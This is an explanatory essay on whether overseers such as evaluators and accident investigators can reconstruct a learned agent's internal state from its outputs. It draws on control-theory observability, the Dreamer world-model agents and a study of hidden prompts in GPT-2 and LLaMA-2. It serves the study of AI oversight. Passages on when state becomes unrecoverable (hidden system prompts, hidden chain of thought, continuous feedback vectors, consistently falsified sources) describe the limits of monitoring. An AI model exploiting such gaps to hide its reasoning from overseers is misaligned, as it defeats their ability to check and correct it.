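# Observability and interpretability of a learned agent's latent state, and which of them hazard analysis needs

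## What is a learned agent's latent state, and who might want to know it?

A learned agent is a program that chooses its actions with a neural network whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's rules. The agent's current sensor reading rarely contains everything it needs. For example, a delivery robot's camera shows the corridor ahead but not the person who walked behind a pillar two seconds ago. The agent therefore keeps a memory, which is a list of numbers that it updates with each new sensor reading and uses to choose its next action. This list is the agent's latent state, written x from here on.

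Two fields can help someone who wants to know about x. Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, has the concept of observability, which is whether someone can work out a system's internal state from a record of its inputs and outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, studies what the numbers inside a trained network represent and how they produce its behaviour. Someone can have the numbers without knowing what they mean, but people easily confuse observability with interpretability because both involve looking inside a system. It isn't obvious which of the two an accident investigator needs.

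### A latent state built from camera images

The Dreamer family of agents is a good example because its designers defined the latent state explicitly. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM) for PlaNet, an agent that learned simulated control tasks from images alone, and the Dreamer agents inherited it. The third generation, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), handled over 150 tasks with a single configuration and learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples.

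Write $o_t$ for the image at step t and $a_t$ for the action. (The later Dreamer papers use x for the image; here x is always the latent state.) The core of the agent is then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad \text{(recurrent model)}$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \qquad \text{(representation model)}$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{(transition predictor)}$$

$$x_t = (h_t, z_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid x_t) \qquad \text{(policy)}$$

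The sign ~ means that the agent draws the value at random from a probability distribution.

The recurrent model computes $h_t$, the long-term memory, from the whole previous state and the previous action, without randomness and without the new image. The representation model then combines $h_t$ with the new image to produce a distribution, from which the agent draws $z_t$. The transition predictor also produces a distribution for $z_t$, but from $h_t$ alone. A deployed agent can do without the transition predictor, but training depends on it because it lets the system run forward without images and practise on imagined sequences. The second-generation agent learned its Atari policies from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of inputs it received from the games.

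In the PlaNet paper, Hafner and colleagues argue for splitting the state into a deterministic part and a random part. A purely deterministic state, they say, can't represent several possible futures, and a planner will exploit its errors. A purely random state tends to lose information because it is drawn afresh at every step. Their experiments indicated that good planning needed both parts.

The policy, the network that selects actions, takes only $x_t$ as input. It doesn't receive the image or the history, and the agent doesn't search ahead when it acts. The agent's past can therefore affect its next action only through $x_t$.

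Much of the information in an image is lost when it is encoded into the latent state. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), $z_t$ is a set of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so it holds at most 160 bits. The image was 64 by 64 grey pixels, or 32,768 bits at 256 shades per pixel. Images are highly redundant, so the loss of useful information is much smaller than that ratio suggests, but an image enters the state only through $z_t$.

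What $x_t$ retains depends on training, which adjusts the networks so that a decoder can reconstruct the image from $x_t$ and other predictors can forecast the reward, the score that the agent learns to maximise. A further term, with a small weight, pulls the representation of each image towards what the transition predictor predicts without seeing that image. Nothing in the objective requires any number in $x_t$ to represent something a person would name. Of the two main training signals, the images matter far more. In the 2020 paper's experiments, stopping the image signal from shaping the state lowered performance on 51 of 55 Atari games, whereas stopping the reward signal lowered it on 22 and raised it on 15.

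The 2020 agent matched or beat its rivals on most of the 55 games but did poorly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that such a small object contributes too little to the reconstruction error for training to make the state represent it. If they are right, the state left out the most important object in the game.

The RSSM is one design among several. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses the same scheme of recurrent update, encoder, latent dynamics and decoder as a general template for world models, meaning learned models of how an environment responds to actions. Some agents keep this outline but replace the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists examples, and Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable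 World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), is another. Its transformer works on a sequence of past image representations and actions, and the policy takes its input from special "agent tokens" that draw on the rest of the sequence. Dreamer 4 has no single $h_t$ that passes from step to step. The closest equivalent to x is the processed history that the transformer still holds, so the state is much larger and its boundary is a matter of convention.

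### What an outside party can record

An agent's output, in the sense used throughout, is whatever an outside party can record of it. How much that is depends on access.

A party with outside access gets only the agent's actions and its text. For a language-model agent, the text sometimes includes the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A party with inside access also gets the weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) and the activations (the numbers that the network computes as it runs, including x). Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call these two extremes black-box and white-box access. They also describe intermediate levels, such as an interface that returns the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, and a separate category called "outside-the-box" access, which covers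 documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

Most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often restrict outside evaluators to queries and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought added. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, with full white-box access only at the top. They acknowledge that deeper access raises the risk of leaks and theft, but think safeguards from other industries can probably contain it.

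A developer's engineer who stores the agent's activations can therefore look x up, because x is one of the outputs. An outside evaluator of the same agent has to infer x from its behaviour, if that is possible at all.

### First definitions

A system is observable if no two different internal states give the same outputs under every input. Someone who knows how an observable system works can feed it suitable inputs, record the outputs and calculate the state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the concept around 1960 for linear systems, where a short calculation on the system's equations (the rank test) determines whether the system is observable. A train whose only instrument is a speedometer is not observable. The speed record gives the distance the train has covered but not where it started, so two trains that leave different stations and accelerate alike produce identical records, however long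 they run. Their positions are therefore indistinguishable states. Observability concerns only whether the state can be recovered from the record, so a person could recover the numbers that make up the state without knowing what they mean.

Mechanistic interpretability begins once a network's internal numbers are available. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count a network's decision-making as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. They mention a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform (a decomposition into waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations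 in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a narrower definition, which requires an explanation to refer to real entities inside the network, trace a causal chain from them to the behaviour, and make predictions that could fail. By their standard, someone who reads a model's chain of thought is explaining the system as a whole and isn't doing mechanistic interpretability. Researchers build and test mechanistic explanations with probes (small models that read a named variable off the activations) and interventions (deliberate changes to the activations).

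Safety engineers may want a learned agent's latent state to be observable or interpretable. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard-analysis method, treats accidents as failures of control and traces many of them to a controller's mistaken model of the thing it controls.

### Three meanings of "observability"

The word has two other uses that turn up in discussions of AI agents.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, usually use "latent state" to mean the agent's own view of its surroundings. The PlaNet paper treats each task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent receives clues about the environment's hidden state and tries to infer that state from them. It does so because a single image generally doesn't reveal the full state of the environment. In one task, for example, a cart can roll out of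 the fixed camera's view.

When we apply control theorists' concept of observability to an agent, the hidden state is now inside the agent, and an overseer, such as a developer, evaluator or accident investigator, is trying to recover it.

Software engineers use "observability" in another sense, calling a running service observable when they can find out what went wrong from its logs, metrics and traces. For an AI agent, this usually means storing a record of its prompts, tool calls and actions.

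An agent can do well in one of these respects and badly in another. A chess program has the entire board as its input, but a spectator who sees only its moves may be unable to recover its internal state. Even with a flawless log of an agent's actions, an overseer can't tell from the log alone whether two different internal states could have produced it. From here on, "observability" without a qualifier means that an overseer can reconstruct the agent's latent state from its outputs.

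### A suspected false belief

Suppose a warehouse robot with an RSSM drives into a worker who stepped out from behind a rack. The engineer investigating the collision suspects that the robot acted on a false belief: its latent state represented the aisle as clear when it wasn't. ("Belief" is the field's technical term for an estimate of the hidden state of the world.) What would she need to know to confirm her suspicion?

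She first wants the value of x at that moment. If the robot stored its activations, she has it. If it stored only images and actions, she can run the same weights over that record, but $z_t$ is sampled at random, so the rerun may draw different values. DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into each variable's distribution, so no value ever has probability 1. There are 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Even if the network puts all its own probability on one value for every variable, at least one variable takes a different value with probability $1 - (0.99 + 0.01/32)^{32}$, or about 27 per cent, at every step. Unless the log includes the random draws, the rerun gives her an x that the robot could have had, but not necessarily the one it did have.

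She would also have to know which aspect of x stands for a person in the aisle. Using the decoder to turn x back into an image and looking for the worker is unreliable, because the policy never uses the decoder, and a worker who is missing from the image may still be present in x in some form that affects the action. The information may instead never have entered x, as perhaps with the pinball. In that case the robot had no belief about the worker, which needs a different repair from a wrong belief. x may also have been right and the policy still chose a bad action. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know what the policy does with that aspect of x, for example whether the robot brakes when she changes it.

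A low uncertainty estimate from the robot wouldn't reassure her much. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks and measured uncertainty by the disagreement among five separately trained predictors. When the models ran forward without new images, the imagined sequences could drift towards regions of latent space that training had covered well. Disagreement fell there, even as the sequences moved further from what would really have happened. A working robot gets a new image at every step, which should correct much of this drift. Berger and colleagues also treat their plots of the drift as observations, not definitive findings. The result applies most directly to a robot whose camera is blocked, or whose policy learned from such imagined sequences.

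Finally, she needs the truth about the aisle from a source other than the robot, such as a ceiling camera, because a belief is false only if it doesn't match the world. An outside evaluator could get that footage as easily as she could. He would also have the robot's commands, but perhaps nothing else, so he would already be unsure of the value of x.

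## When can an internal state be reconstructed from outputs?

The outside evaluator wants to infer the warehouse robot's internal state x from the commands it issues, but a different state might have produced the same commands. Two different states p and q are indistinguishable if they give the same outputs under every sequence of inputs. A system is observable if it has no such pair.

The definition covers every sequence of inputs, so p and q are distinguishable if even one sequence separates them, including one the overseer would never have thought of trying.

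### The rank test

The theory is most complete for linear systems, in which the next state and the output are weighted sums of the current numbers:

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t)$$

Here the state x(t) is a list of n numbers, u(t) is the input and y(t) is the output. The matrix A describes how the state changes on its own, B describes how the input affects the state, and C describes which combinations of the n numbers appear in the output. A trained network isn't linear, but the linear case shows what reconstruction involves.

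Suppose the overseer knows A, B, C and the inputs, and wants x(0). Running the equations forward gives

$$y(0) = Cx(0)$$
$$y(1) = CAx(0) + CBu(0)$$
$$y(2) = CA^2x(0) + CABu(0) + CBu(1)$$

and so on. Every term that contains u is something he can calculate, so he subtracts it. Writing $\tilde{y}$ for what remains, and stacking n steps, he has

$$\begin{bmatrix} \tilde{y}(0) \\ \tilde{y}(1) \\ \vdots \\ \tilde{y}(n-1) \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix} x(0) = \mathcal{O}\,x(0)$$

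The matrix $\mathcal{O}$ is the observability matrix. Its rank is the largest number of its rows that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is n, the outputs give n independent equations for the n unknowns in x(0), so only one x(0) satisfies them. If the rank is lower, some non-zero q satisfies $\mathcal{O}q = 0$, so x(0) and x(0) + q produce identical outputs. The system is therefore observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank n.

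A state that is unobservable over n steps is unobservable over any number of steps, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, $A^n$ is a weighted sum of the lower powers of A, so the row $CA^n$ adds no information to $\mathcal{O}$. Choosing different inputs doesn't make the state observable either, because the overseer subtracts their effect before solving for the state.

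The train with only a speedometer fails this test. Let its state be (speed, position), and let each step add the speed to the position. The textbook chapter *Controllability and Observability* works through the same matrices:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rank is 1, so speed readings cannot reveal the starting position. If a position sensor replaces the speedometer, C = (0, 1) and the rows become (0, 1) and (1, 1). These rows are independent, so position readings also reveal the speed.

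In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman called a linear function of the state observable if measurements taken over a finite time determine its exact value. He called the whole system completely observable if every linear function of its state is observable, and proved that this holds if and only if a set of n vectors, built from the output weights and the system's dynamics, is linearly independent.

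### Two beliefs in a landing controller

Take a landing controller that carries two numbers from step to step. $x_1$ is its belief about altitude and $x_2$ is its belief about ground contact, a score that is higher the more strongly the controller's state represents the craft as touching the ground. The values are invented to keep the arithmetic short. With no input, each step multiplies the altitude belief by 0.9 and the contact belief by 0.5, and the only output is their sum:

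$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad x(0) = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The output at step 0 is 2 + 1 = 3. The state then becomes (1.8, 0.5), so the output at step 1 is 2.3. An overseer who has only these two outputs solves

$$x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad 0.9x_1 + 0.5x_2 = 2.3$$

Multiplying the left equation by 0.9 and subtracting the right one leaves $0.4x_2 = 0.4$, so $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$. He can recover both beliefs, even though the signal never showed either alone, because they fade at different rates. If both faded at 0.9, the rows of $\mathcal{O}$ would be (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), the rank would be 1, and he could learn the sum of the beliefs but not how it divides between them.

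Estimation can begin before the whole record is available. Kalman also gave a scheme that runs a copy of the system alongside the real one, compares the predicted output with the actual one, and corrects each state variable by a fixed multiple of the difference. With the best multiples, the estimate is exact after at most n measurements. For the landing controller, these are 2.25 for altitude and −1.25 for contact. An initial guess of (0, 0) gives a predicted output of 0. The actual output is 3, so the corrected estimate is (6.75, −3.75), and one step of the model turns it into (6.075, −1.875). This estimate is still far off, and its predicted output is 4.2. The actual output is 2.3, a difference of −1.9, so the correction is (−4.275, 2.375). The result is (1.8, 0.5), the true state at step 1.

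Now suppose that the output shows only the altitude belief, so C = (1, 0). Then

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the rank falls to 1. The outputs are 2, 1.8, 1.62 and so on, whether the contact belief started at 0, 1 or 100. A controller that was certain of touchdown and one that had no such belief leave the same record. In the terms of Gilbert (1963), an unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can establish by measuring the available outputs.

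A belief that doesn't appear directly in the output can still be recovered through its effect on later outputs. If C is still (1, 0) but the contact belief now feeds into the altitude belief, making the next altitude belief $0.9x_1 + 0.2x_2$, then the outputs from (2, 1) are 2 and 2.0. With a contact belief of zero, the output at step 1 would have been 1.8, so the extra 0.2 means that $x_2 = 1$. The contact belief couldn't be recovered in the earlier version because it never affected the output.

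### Observability comes in degrees

A system can pass this yes-or-no rank test and still be useless to an overseer whose measurements contain small errors. Suppose the contact belief keeps 0.89 of its value at each step instead of 0.5, so that it fades almost as slowly as the altitude belief. The rows of $\mathcal{O}$ are now (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.89), which are independent, so the rank is still 2. From the same starting state, the outputs are 3 and 2.69.

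If the instrument rounds to one decimal place, the overseer reads 3 and 2.7, solves his two equations, and gets (3, 0). An error of 0.01 in one output has changed the altitude estimate from 2 to 3 and the contact belief estimate from 1 to 0. In the original system, with rates of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error gives (2.025, 0.975), a shift of 0.025 in each estimate.

The observability Gramian measures this sensitivity. Over k steps it is

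$$W_k = \mathcal{O}_k^{\mathsf T}\mathcal{O}_k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} (A^i)^{\mathsf T} C^{\mathsf T} C A^i$$

where $\mathcal{O}_k$ stacks the first k blocks of rows, from $C$ to $CA^{k-1}$. If two starting states differ by d, the squared differences between their output records add up to $d^{\mathsf T} W_k d$. The smallest eigenvalue of $W_k$ is the least that this total can be when the states are one unit apart. If it is zero, some pair of states is indistinguishable, which is the rank test again. If it is positive but tiny, some pair is distinguishable in principle and nearly identical in practice.

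| | Fading rates 0.9 and 0.5 | Fading rates 0.9 and 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in altitude estimate from an error of 0.01 at step 1 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, two outputs | 0.053 | 0.000028 |
| Smallest eigenvalue, endless record | 0.62 | 0.0064 |

The square root of 0.000028 is about 0.005, so in the system with nearly equal rates, two states one unit apart can produce pairs of outputs that differ by only 0.005 in total. A longer record doesn't help with the rank, but it does help here because it averages out errors. However, both beliefs are fading, so later outputs add less and less, and even an endless record raises the difference only to about 0.08.

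The timing of measurements also affects whether a state can be reconstructed. Dahleh and his co-authors give the example of an oscillating particle whose position is sampled at regular intervals. If the samples are exactly half a period apart, the position flips sign each time, whatever the velocity, so the velocity is unobservable. Sampling slightly more often makes it observable again. An overseer's choice of logging interval alone can therefore make part of a system's state unobservable.

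### Recovering one belief instead of the whole state

An investigator who suspects a false belief about ground contact doesn't need every number in x. She needs one function of it. For a linear system, write that target as Fx, where F is a row of weights (or several rows, for several targets). The system is functionally observable for F if the outputs and inputs determine Fx, and the condition is

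$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal{O} \\ F \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}(\mathcal{O})$$

The target Fx can be reconstructed from the outputs exactly when adding F as a row beneath the observability matrix $\mathcal{O}$ does not raise its rank. If the rank stays the same, F is a weighted sum of the rows of $\mathcal{O}$, and the same weighted sum of the outputs gives Fx. If the rank rises, some change q to the state alters Fx without changing any output, so two controllers with different values of the target can produce the same outputs.

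In the version of the landing controller that outputs only its altitude belief, the rows of $\mathcal{O}$ are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0). The altitude belief, F = (1, 0), is functionally observable because adding that row leaves the rank at 1. The contact belief, F = (0, 1), is not, because adding its row raises the rank to 2. When the output is the sum of two beliefs that fade at the same rate, the sum is functionally observable but neither belief is on its own.

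Kalman's 1960 definition of observability started with single linear functions of the state and called the whole state observable only if every such function was. Work on functional observers, which estimate a linear function of the state as the system runs, followed in the 1970s. For example, *Observability and Observers of Discrete-Time Linear Control Systems* (Inoue, 1974) covers the design of both state observers and functional observers, including for systems whose matrix A has no inverse.

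Large networks have revived interest in estimating only selected parts of a system's state. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, point out that nobody can put a sensor on each of the tens of billions of neurons in a human brain, or on every node of a big technological system. Even where a small set of sensors makes the whole state observable in principle, an observer that estimates it is about as large as the network, and its estimates may be poor. The rank calculation used to test observability also becomes numerically unreliable at that size.

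Their remedy is to look at which variables influence which, ignoring how strong each influence is. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first enters the second's update. A target is recoverable, for almost all values of the strengths, if a path of arrows leads from it to some sensor and a further technical condition holds, which it always does if each target depends on its own previous value. The landing controller fits this result. With C = (1, 0) and no link between the beliefs, no path leads from contact to the output. Once contact feeds into altitude, a path exists.

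One example has ten variables and two sensors. Its observability matrix has rank 9, so the full state cannot be reconstructed from the outputs, but the chosen target can. The observer estimates only two quantities, the target and one auxiliary variable. It needs the auxiliary variable because the rank condition guarantees only that an observer exists, and building one that runs in real time usually requires tracking extra variables that drive the target. In a similar system that is fully observable, an observer for all the unmeasured variables would have to estimate eight.

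A learned agent's state may contain thousands of numbers, so an investigator is more likely to be able to reconstruct a particular function of the state than the whole state. She has to specify that function first, however. The landing controller example supplied the labels "altitude" and "contact", but a learned agent's state may not come with such labels.

### Nonlinear systems and the cost of "local"

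Neural networks are nonlinear, so the rank test doesn't apply to them directly. The standard extension is due to Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*. They consider systems of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad y = g(x)$$

in continuous time, where f and g are smooth functions and the state has m dimensions. Indistinguishability means the same as before, but two convenient features of linear systems disappear.

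In a linear system, if two states produce different outputs under one input, they do so under every input. Hermann and Krener note that a nonlinear system can be observable even though some inputs fail to distinguish some states. For example, a controller might store a fixed number $x_1$ and a running total $x_2$, add $u \cdot x_1$ to the total at each step, and output the total. $x_1$ doesn't affect the output while the input $u$ stays at zero, but if $u$ is set to 1, the total grows by $x_1$ at every step. An overseer who only watches such a system in ordinary use may never learn what one deliberate test would reveal.

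If two states of a linear system are indistinguishable, so are any two states that differ by a fraction of the same gap, so a failure of observability always appears between nearby states too. In a nonlinear system, a state can be distinguishable from all nearby states but indistinguishable from one far away.

Hermann and Krener's test checks whether a state can be distinguished from nearby states. It uses the output functions, their rates of change under each constant input, the rates of change of those, and so on. The gradient of each function gives its response to small changes in the state. If the gradients at a state x together span all m dimensions, any small change to x alters at least one of these functions. The system is then "locally weakly observable" at x, which roughly means that an overseer can tell x from nearby states without waiting for the system to travel far. For linear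 systems, the test reduces to the standard rank condition, and local and global observability are equivalent.

Their own counterexample shows what the restriction to neighbours costs. Let the state be a single number that the input pushes up or down, and let the outputs be its cosine and sine:

$$\dot{x} = u, \qquad y_1 = \cos x, \qquad y_2 = \sin x$$

The gradients, −sin x and cos x, are never both zero, so the system passes the test at every x. But adding any whole multiple of 2π to x leaves both outputs unchanged, now and for every future input. For example, if x is the angle of a rotating joint with a cable running through it, the outputs determine exactly which way the joint points but not how many turns it has made, and too many turns will snap the cable.

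The test may be enough for an overseer who already knows that the state lies in a small region and needs only to determine its value there. He can't rely on it to rule out a very different belief, because that belief may correspond to a state far from the one he assumes.

### The state then and the state now

All the calculations so far recover x(0), the state at the start of the record. An investigator may care more about the state at the end, when the controller issued its last command. A system is reconstructible if its past and present outputs, together with its inputs, determine its current state. Researchers have never settled on a name for this property. In *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968), Kalman called it "constructibility" and admitted in a footnote that earlier writers, starting with himself in 1960, had called it "observability".

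If a linear system is observable, it is also reconstructible, because someone who knows x(0), the model and the inputs can run the equations forward to the present. The reverse can fail when the system erases part of its state. Suppose the landing controller outputs only its altitude belief and resets its contact belief to zero at every step. The overseer can't recover the contact belief at step 0 from the outputs, but knows without measuring anything that it is zero from step 1 onwards. Dahleh and colleagues show that, in general, a linear system in discrete time is reconstructible if every difference in the initial state that doesn't affect the outputs becomes zero within n steps. If A has an inverse, no nonzero difference ever becomes zero, so the two properties are equivalent.

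In the original landing controller with C = (1, 0), the current contact belief cannot be recovered exactly from the outputs, because it halves at each step but never reaches zero. After ten steps, though, a belief that started at 1 is below 0.001. Control theorists call a system detectable if the part of its state that the outputs don't reveal decays toward zero like this, and detectability is enough for many practical purposes.

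*Controllability and Observability* defines observability as the ability to work out a state from the outputs that follow it, and reconstructibility as the ability to work it out from the outputs that precede it. Which property matters depends on when the overseer needs to know the state. An accident investigator can use outputs from before and after the fatal command, if the machine survived long enough to record them. A monitor meant to stop the command has only the outputs up to that moment.

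### What every version assumes

Every result above assumes that the overseer knows the model and the inputs, and that the sensor readings are reliable. The mathematics alone does not show when one of these assumptions is false.

A wrong model can produce a wrong reconstruction with no sign of error. Suppose the overseer of the original landing controller believes the contact belief fades at 0.6, when the true rate is 0.5. He reads 3 and 2.3 as before, solves his equations, and gets about (1.67, 1.33) instead of (2, 1). Two equations in two unknowns almost always have a solution, so these two readings can't reveal the mistake. A third reading could, because his model predicts 1.83 for the output at step 2 and the actual value is 1.87. The usual protection against a bad model is to take more measurements than the calculation needs.

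An overseer cannot always recover the model by watching the system. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable, meaning that the inputs can also steer it. Even for that part, the relation does not fix the coordinates, so an overseer cannot tell from the inputs and outputs alone which internal number is the altitude belief. An overseer who has the equations, or a network's weights, is in a much better position than one who has to infer them from behaviour.

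Unrecorded inputs cause similar errors. If an unlogged sensor reading raises the altitude belief by 0.1 between steps 0 and 1, the output at step 1 is 2.4, and the overseer's answer for the starting state becomes (2.25, 0.75). A random draw inside the agent, like the one that produces $z_t$ in the RSSM, has the same effect. An exercise by Dahleh and his co-authors covers an exception. An observable system's initial state can be recovered without knowing the inputs if they are delayed enough that none affects the first n outputs. In the landing controller, this would happen if every input raised one belief and lowered the other by the same amount.

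Reporting is faithful when the output is Cx, or g(x) in the nonlinear case. A faithful output can still mislead people. If a controller always reports the negative of its altitude belief, an overseer who knows this can change a sign in C and lose no information. But he can be misled if he doesn't know, or if someone tampers with the signal before it reaches him. Montanari and colleagues apply their functional observers to cyber-attacks on power grids, where an attacker feeds false measurements to the operators. The observers estimate chosen quantities from limited data, so the operators can compare information from different sources and detect fake measurements in real time. This fails if the attacker falsifies all the sources consistently. If an agent's only output is its own text, the overseer has no second source to compare it with.

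## Can a neural network's internal state be reconstructed from what it outputs?

An overseer who sees only a language model's text may still be able to work out the model's internal state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) studied when this is possible in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models*, which they believe is the first study of the observability of language models. Their main theorem is that the text a language model has written eventually determines its state. This result is nearly trivial, and it fails if the model has an input that the overseer can't see.

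### The state as a window of text

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A selection rule picks one token, the program adds it to the sequence, and the cycle repeats. The model reads only the last c tokens, its context window, so once the window is full, the oldest token drops out each time a new one is added.

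Liu and colleagues treat this window as the state of a dynamical system. They call it x, but it is w here, to keep it apart from the latent state. If the positions run from 1 (oldest) to c (newest), one step of the system is

$$w_i(t+1) = w_{i+1}(t) \ \text{ for } i < c, \qquad w_c(t+1) = u(t)$$

$$u(t) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad y(t) = \varphi(w(t))$$

where φ is the trained network, y(t) is its list of scores, π is the selection rule and u(t) is the token it picks. The overseer records u(0), u(1) and so on.

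By the theorem, this record determines the newest t tokens in the window after t steps, and the whole window from t = c onwards. The proof works backwards from the newest token in the window. The model has just picked that token, so $w_c(t) = u(t-1)$. The token before it was the newest one a step earlier, so $w_{c-1}(t) = w_c(t-1) = u(t-2)$. Repeating this argument gives $w_{c-t+1}(t) = u(0)$, which accounts for t positions. The window has only c positions, so after c steps the record determines all of them.

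For example, suppose the window holds three tokens, the prompt is "the cat sat", and the model writes "on", "the" and "mat". The overseer has read these three words, so he knows the window now contains "on the mat". He can't recover the prompt from them, because "the dog lay" might have led to the same output. The state is therefore reconstructible but not necessarily observable. Liu and colleagues make it observable by adding the prompt to what the overseer can see, which is reasonable if he wrote the prompt.

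The result is nearly trivial because the state is a copy of the output. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, describes the window as "just a copy of the data" and reserves the term "mental state" for the activations. The activations don't appear in the text, but they are a fixed function of the window and the weights, so anyone who has both can calculate them by running the network again. An overseer who has only the text knows the window but can't calculate the activations.

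Sampling tokens at random doesn't prevent reconstruction. Unlike the random draws in the warehouse robot's RSSM, each random draw in a language model is a token it outputs, so the overseer has a record of it.

In practice, the overseer relies more on knowing the prompt than on waiting for the model's own text to replace everything else in the context window, because most conversations end long before that happens. GPT-2, from 2019, had a window of 1,024 tokens, but current models can take hundreds of thousands.

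### What breaks the theorem

Many providers put a system prompt, instructions that the user doesn't see, before the conversation. If the prompt always stays in the context window, the overseer can't learn that part of the state by waiting. The same problem arises when a developer hides a model's chain of thought, because those tokens are also in the window.

The theorem also fails if the model feeds back a vector of continuous numbers instead of a token. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, while the vector from which the smallest GPT-2 computes its scores has 768 numbers and can carry thousands of bits. If that vector goes back into the network and the overseer sees only the token, the overseer's record is no longer a copy of the state. Liu and colleagues prove that the state of some such networks is neither observable nor reconstructible.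 They construct a network whose state never leaves a bounded region and whose visible output is the same everywhere in that region, so the overseer always records the same value. Their proof doesn't show that training produces such networks.

The theorem about the window doesn't apply to the warehouse robot either, because the numbers the robot carries from step to step aren't copies of its commands.

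### How much a hidden prompt conceals

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of hidden inputs on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters. Both are old and small by current standards. The researchers added one hidden slot at the front of the window and gave it four kinds of content:

- a fixed token from the vocabulary (a verbal system prompt)
- a fixed vector that matches no token, made by averaging ten random tokens (a non-verbal system prompt)
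- a blend of the m tokens with the highest scores at the previous step (one-step memory)
- a running average of such blends over the whole history (infinite memory)

For the fixed token, they tried 100 different tokens in the slot. For the two kinds of memory, they fixed the slot's starting content and varied m from 1 to 20. The user prompts were sentences from a standard collection of film reviews. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so their outputs were not random.

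For each user prompt p, the researchers compared the text that the different hidden contents produced over as many as 100 tokens. Their measure is the size of the largest group of hidden trajectories that give the same text:

$$Q_\tau(p) = \max_{u_{1:\tau}} \#\{\, y_{1:\tau} \in \mathcal{R}(p,\tau) \;:\; \pi(y_{1:\tau}) = u_{1:\tau} \,\}$$

Here τ is the number of tokens the overseer has read, and $\mathcal{R}(p,\tau)$ is the set of all trajectories that the candidate hidden contents can produce. The system is observable for that prompt if Q is 1.

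| Hidden content | Largest indistinguishable group, GPT-2 | Largest indistinguishable group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal prompt | about 35% | about 20% |
| Non-verbal prompt | about 70% | about 15% |
| One-step memory | about 80% | about 30% |

None of the four kinds was observable on either model, including infinite memory, for which Liu and colleagues state no percentage. The 35 per cent means about 35 of the 100 hidden tokens led GPT-2 to produce exactly the same text. The rest may not all have been distinguishable from one another, because they could have formed smaller groups with identical outputs.

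A single GPT-2 token has about 50,000 possible values, more than enough to distinguish the 100 candidate hidden tokens. The output text didn't distinguish them because replacing one with another never changed which token had the highest score. An overseer who sees the scores might do much better than one who sees only the words, but the experiments didn't test this.

These percentages are hard to extrapolate to current systems. LLaMA-2-7B concealed less than GPT-2 in every row, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Liu and colleagues also hid only a single token or vector, whereas a real system prompt can run to many pages. A long prompt probably affects the text more than one token does, but there are also far more possible long prompts to distinguish between.

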